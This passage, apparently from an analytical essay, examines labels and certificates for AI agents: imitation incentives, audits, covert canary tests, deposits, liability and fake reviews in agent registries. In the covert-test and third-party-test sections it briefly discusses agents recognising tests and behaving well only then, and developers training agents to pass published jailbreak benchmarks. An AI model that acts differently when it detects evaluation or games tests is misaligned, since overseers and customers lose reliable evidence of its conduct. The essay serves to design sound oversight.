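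A label with a modest reward can therefore work with modest audits if safe agents only have to show what they already do. Receivers can use the label to find these agents, but the reward is too small to make the other 30 honest agents improve. Those agents would change their conduct only for a benefit above 6, and keeping imitators out at that level requires q to be above 25%.

### A label that binds whoever carries it

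Imitation is worthwhile because an imitator can carry the label and still misbehave. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) analyses a label that prevents this. In its model, people meet at random and play a Prisoner's Dilemma once, each acting through an AI. Both do well if both cooperate, but each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. Some people are selfish, and others are conditional cooperators, who prefer to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Nobody can see another person's type.

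Each of two people chooses either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one, and sees the other's choice before acting. In the basic model, selfish people never choose the moral AI, because it would force them to cooperate. Instead, they keep an unconstrained AI and profit by exploiting people who have given up the option to defect.

The size of this advantage can be worked out from Ao and Wu's illustrative payoffs. Mutual cooperation pays each person 3 and mutual defection pays 1. Someone who defects against a cooperator gets 5, and the cooperator gets nothing. Conditional cooperators also get satisfaction worth 3 from mutual cooperation. Suppose they make up 40% of the population:

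| | Without the moral AI | With the moral AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators who choose it | – | 70% |
| Average material payoff of conditional cooperators | 1.00 | 1.31 |
| Average material payoff of selfish people | 1.00 | 2.12 |

Everyone earns more than before, but selfish people gain most. Ao and Wu assume that the type with the higher material payoff slowly becomes more common, so the share of conditional cooperators falls towards one sixth. At that point people stop choosing the moral AI, even though nobody has faked the label.

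The outcome can change if people can refuse to deal with someone after seeing which AI that person uses. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses anyone who doesn't. Selfish people join because they would otherwise lose the cooperative deals, and both types earn 3. People then can't infer anyone's character from the label, but they can rely on it because it controls what the person's AI does. However, selfish people still do better in other equilibria of the model, so a right to refuse doesn't guarantee this outcome.

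These results assume that people can see the label and that the constraint nearly always holds. Ao and Wu relax both assumptions slightly. With the same payoffs, if people notice each other's AI only 80% of the time, conditional cooperators abandon the moral AI once their share falls to about 21% rather than 17%. If the constraint fails 10% of the time, they keep using it until their share falls to about 16%, because its users sometimes regain the option to defect.

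Real agents differ from the model more than these variations do. People often deal with each other repeatedly, and someone who cheats may lose future business or face a penalty. Current agent cards also do not certify what an agent is unable to do, as Ao and Wu acknowledge, so an operator could name a constrained AI on the card and run an unconstrained one. Selfish people would then have good reason to imitate, since they could use the label to attract cooperation and still defect.

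### What each remedy does to the cost of faking

Few existing labels physically restrict an agent, so most remedies have to raise the cost of faking. In the model with audits, that cost is 1 + 20q, so a remedy can raise the initial cost of 1, the chance q of being caught, or the penalty of 20.

| Remedy | Effect on an imitator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party tests | Faking takes more work and is likelier to fail | The developer may choose and pay the tester |
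| Covert tests | Good conduct during announced tests is no longer enough | The agent may recognise the test |
| Deposits | The imitator can't escape the penalty by disappearing | Honest agents have to tie up money |
| Liability | Harm or a false claim can lead to a large payment | Someone has to find the operator and prove the case |
| Incident records | Past misconduct reduces future benefits | Operators can hide incidents or fake good reviews |

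#### Third-party tests

AIUC-1, a certificate launched in 2025, shows both the promise and the difficulties of outside testing. It has more than 50 requirements for AI agents and their vendors, with yearly audits and quarterly technical retests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that lists certified companies in its registry, presents the certificate as a sign of independent validation. The quarterly retests give AIUC-1 an advantage over TRUSTe, which failed to carry out many of the yearly checks it promised.

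Zeltser is more cautious in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*. The vendor decides which agent to certify and chooses the auditor, and auditors compete for repeat business. One company, AIUC, writes the framework, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this to the credit rating agencies that took fees from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that its insurance business would lose money on bad certificates. If the insurance covers enough of the harm, this gives AIUC a useful incentive that a company selling only certificates doesn't have.

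Testers also have to keep some of their methods secret. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which measures how well AI models resist attempts to get around their safeguards, notes that making more test prompts public makes it harder to establish that a model was not trained on them. A developer could train its agent to pass the published tests without changing its other behaviour. The paper favours publishing summary results and giving authorised reviewers controlled access to the details.

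*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) considers what evaluators working inside an AI company should publish. If they publish nothing, more companies may agree to host them, but outsiders learn nothing about the risks. Publishing a standard rating would let readers compare companies. For full reports, the paper suggests giving the company a limited time to point out errors and request the removal of sensitive details, while the evaluators keep control of the text. If the company could veto bad results, it could let only the favorable ones be published.

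#### Covert tests

An agent that knows when a test is coming can behave well just for the test. Stone (2026) proposes covert safety tests for agents that sell their services in an online marketplace in *SwarmScore V2 Canary*, an individual internet draft from the company SwarmSync.AI. The draft expired in September 2026 and never became a standard.

Under this scheme, the marketplace sends an agent a harmful request after three to five turns of realistic conversation. Software judges whether the agent refused, hedged or complied, and AI models decide the unclear cases. The marketplace keeps at least 50 prompts and replaces some every month so that agents can't memorise them. Testing starts once an operator's agents together have completed 25 paid transactions or 50 work sessions within 90 days, or a single transaction of at least $5,000. Counting by operator stops a company from avoiding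 the test by spreading its work over many agents.

The number of tests needed depends on how often an imitator misbehaves. If an agent fails 5% of tests, 10 tests have a 40% chance of catching it at least once, and 12 tests have a 46% chance. In the model, q must exceed 45% to deter imitators when the label is worth 10, so 12 tests are just enough. If the agent recognises half of the tests and behaves well in those, it takes 24. Stone's tests run in separate sessions from paid work, which protects customers but may help the agent recognise them.

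Passing also does little to reduce an agent's escrow, the money that the marketplace holds until a job is done. A higher total score lowers the escrow, but safety contributes only 100 of the 1,000 points, so moving from the worst safety score to the best lowers the escrow multiplier by at most 0.08. However, an agent needs a safety score of at least 60 to reach the standard level of trust.

The draft needs more work, including on its arithmetic. Its worked example divides by the number of tests instead of by their total weight, so it gives an agent a safety score of 75 when the draft's own formula gives 89.

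#### Deposits and liability

Penalties don't deter operators that can avoid paying them. If an imitator can start again under a new name for 1, faking costs at most 2, even when audits catch every imitator. A deposit solves this by taking the money in advance. The operator gets it back if the agent behaves well and loses it if an audit or a customer proves a violation.

Deposits work best when audits are good at catching imitators. Suppose the label is worth 10 and the deposit replaces the penalty of 20. If audits catch only 10% of imitators, the deposit has to exceed 90 to deter them. If tying up money costs 5% of the deposit, honest agents pay about 4.5, which is more than the 4 they gain from the label, so they would drop out too. If audits catch 30%, a deposit of just over 30 is enough, and it costs honest agents about 1.5.

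Xiong and colleagues describe three linked registries for AI agents under a standard called ERC-8004. One of them, for independent checks of an agent's work, could use validators that put up money and repeat the task to verify the result. Validators could then lose money if they approved bad work. In May 2026, however, that registry was not yet running on any of the three blockchains the researchers studied.

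Liability doesn't require anyone to pay in advance, and a court can set damages according to the harm. But it works only if the victim can identify the operator and the operator can pay. Responsibility may also be unclear. In the business platforms that Staufer and colleagues studied, one company supplies the model, another builds the platform and a customer configures the agent, so each can blame the others.

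The effect on disclosure depends on what the law penalises. Liability for harm gives every operator a reason to make its agent safer, whether or not the agent has a label. Liability for false claims affects only those who make claims. It deters imitators, but an honest developer unsure of its own test results may also choose to make no claim. Penalising only knowingly false statements would reduce this problem, though it is harder to prove what a company knew.

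#### Incident records

A public record of incidents can expose an imitator that passed every test. But if operators report their own incidents, the most honest operators can look the worst. Suppose two agents each cause ten incidents in a year, and one operator reports all ten while the other reports two. A customer who compares their records would choose the less honest operator.

Letting customers report avoids this but invites fake reviews. ERC-8004's reputation registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but an owner can do so through other accounts. Xiong and colleagues flagged 59% to 91% of the reviewers on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base as coordinated accounts of this sort. Without their reviews, 16% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base had no valid feedback left.

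Requiring proof of payment would make fake reviews more expensive, especially if the marketplace charged a fee that an operator paying itself wouldn't get back. It would also exclude some genuine victims, such as a person whose data an agent leaked while working for someone else.

### Do existing certificates predict behaviour?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published study showing that certified AI agents behave better than comparable uncertified agents. Zeltser's assessment of AIUC-1 covers its rules and incentives but gives no data on incidents. Stone's draft lists the assumption that agents with higher safety scores will have fewer incidents in real use, which Stone planned to check after 90 days of testing.

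The closest evidence comes from simpler labels, the security ratings on agent "skills", which are packages of instructions and sometimes code that teach agents new tasks. Several marketplaces scan skills and show users whether each one looks malicious. According to *Context Matters* (2026), the scanners flag such a large share that either malicious skills are very common or many of the warnings are false alarms. Users can't tell how much to trust a warning without knowing which is true.

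Registration in ERC-8004 is weak evidence that an agent even exists. Xiong and colleagues found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working service. Many registrations were empty placeholders created in bulk. The study had no comparison group, so it doesn't show that registered agents are less honest than others.

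Comparing marketplaces with different entry rules may not show whether stricter rules keep out bad skills, because the publishers also differ. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) scanned 6,309 skills from two marketplaces that control publication differently. Publishers averaged 4.1 sampled skills in one marketplace and 1.7 in the other, and one publisher had 266. A few prolific publishers could therefore make a marketplace look safer or more dangerous, regardless of its rules.

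A proper test of a certificate would compare similar agents with and without it, preferably starting before the certified ones applied. Otherwise, as with the chemical firms in Responsible Care, nobody could tell whether the certificate attracted certain developers or changed how they behaved. The test would also need many agents. If 10% of uncertified agents and 5% of certified ones had a serious incident each year, researchers would need more than 400 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, and the Index covers only 30 agents.

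Researchers could compare certified and uncertified agents without waiting for accidents by giving each agent hundreds of the same hidden tests. These tests would have to differ from the certifier's, because a developer may have prepared its agent for those.
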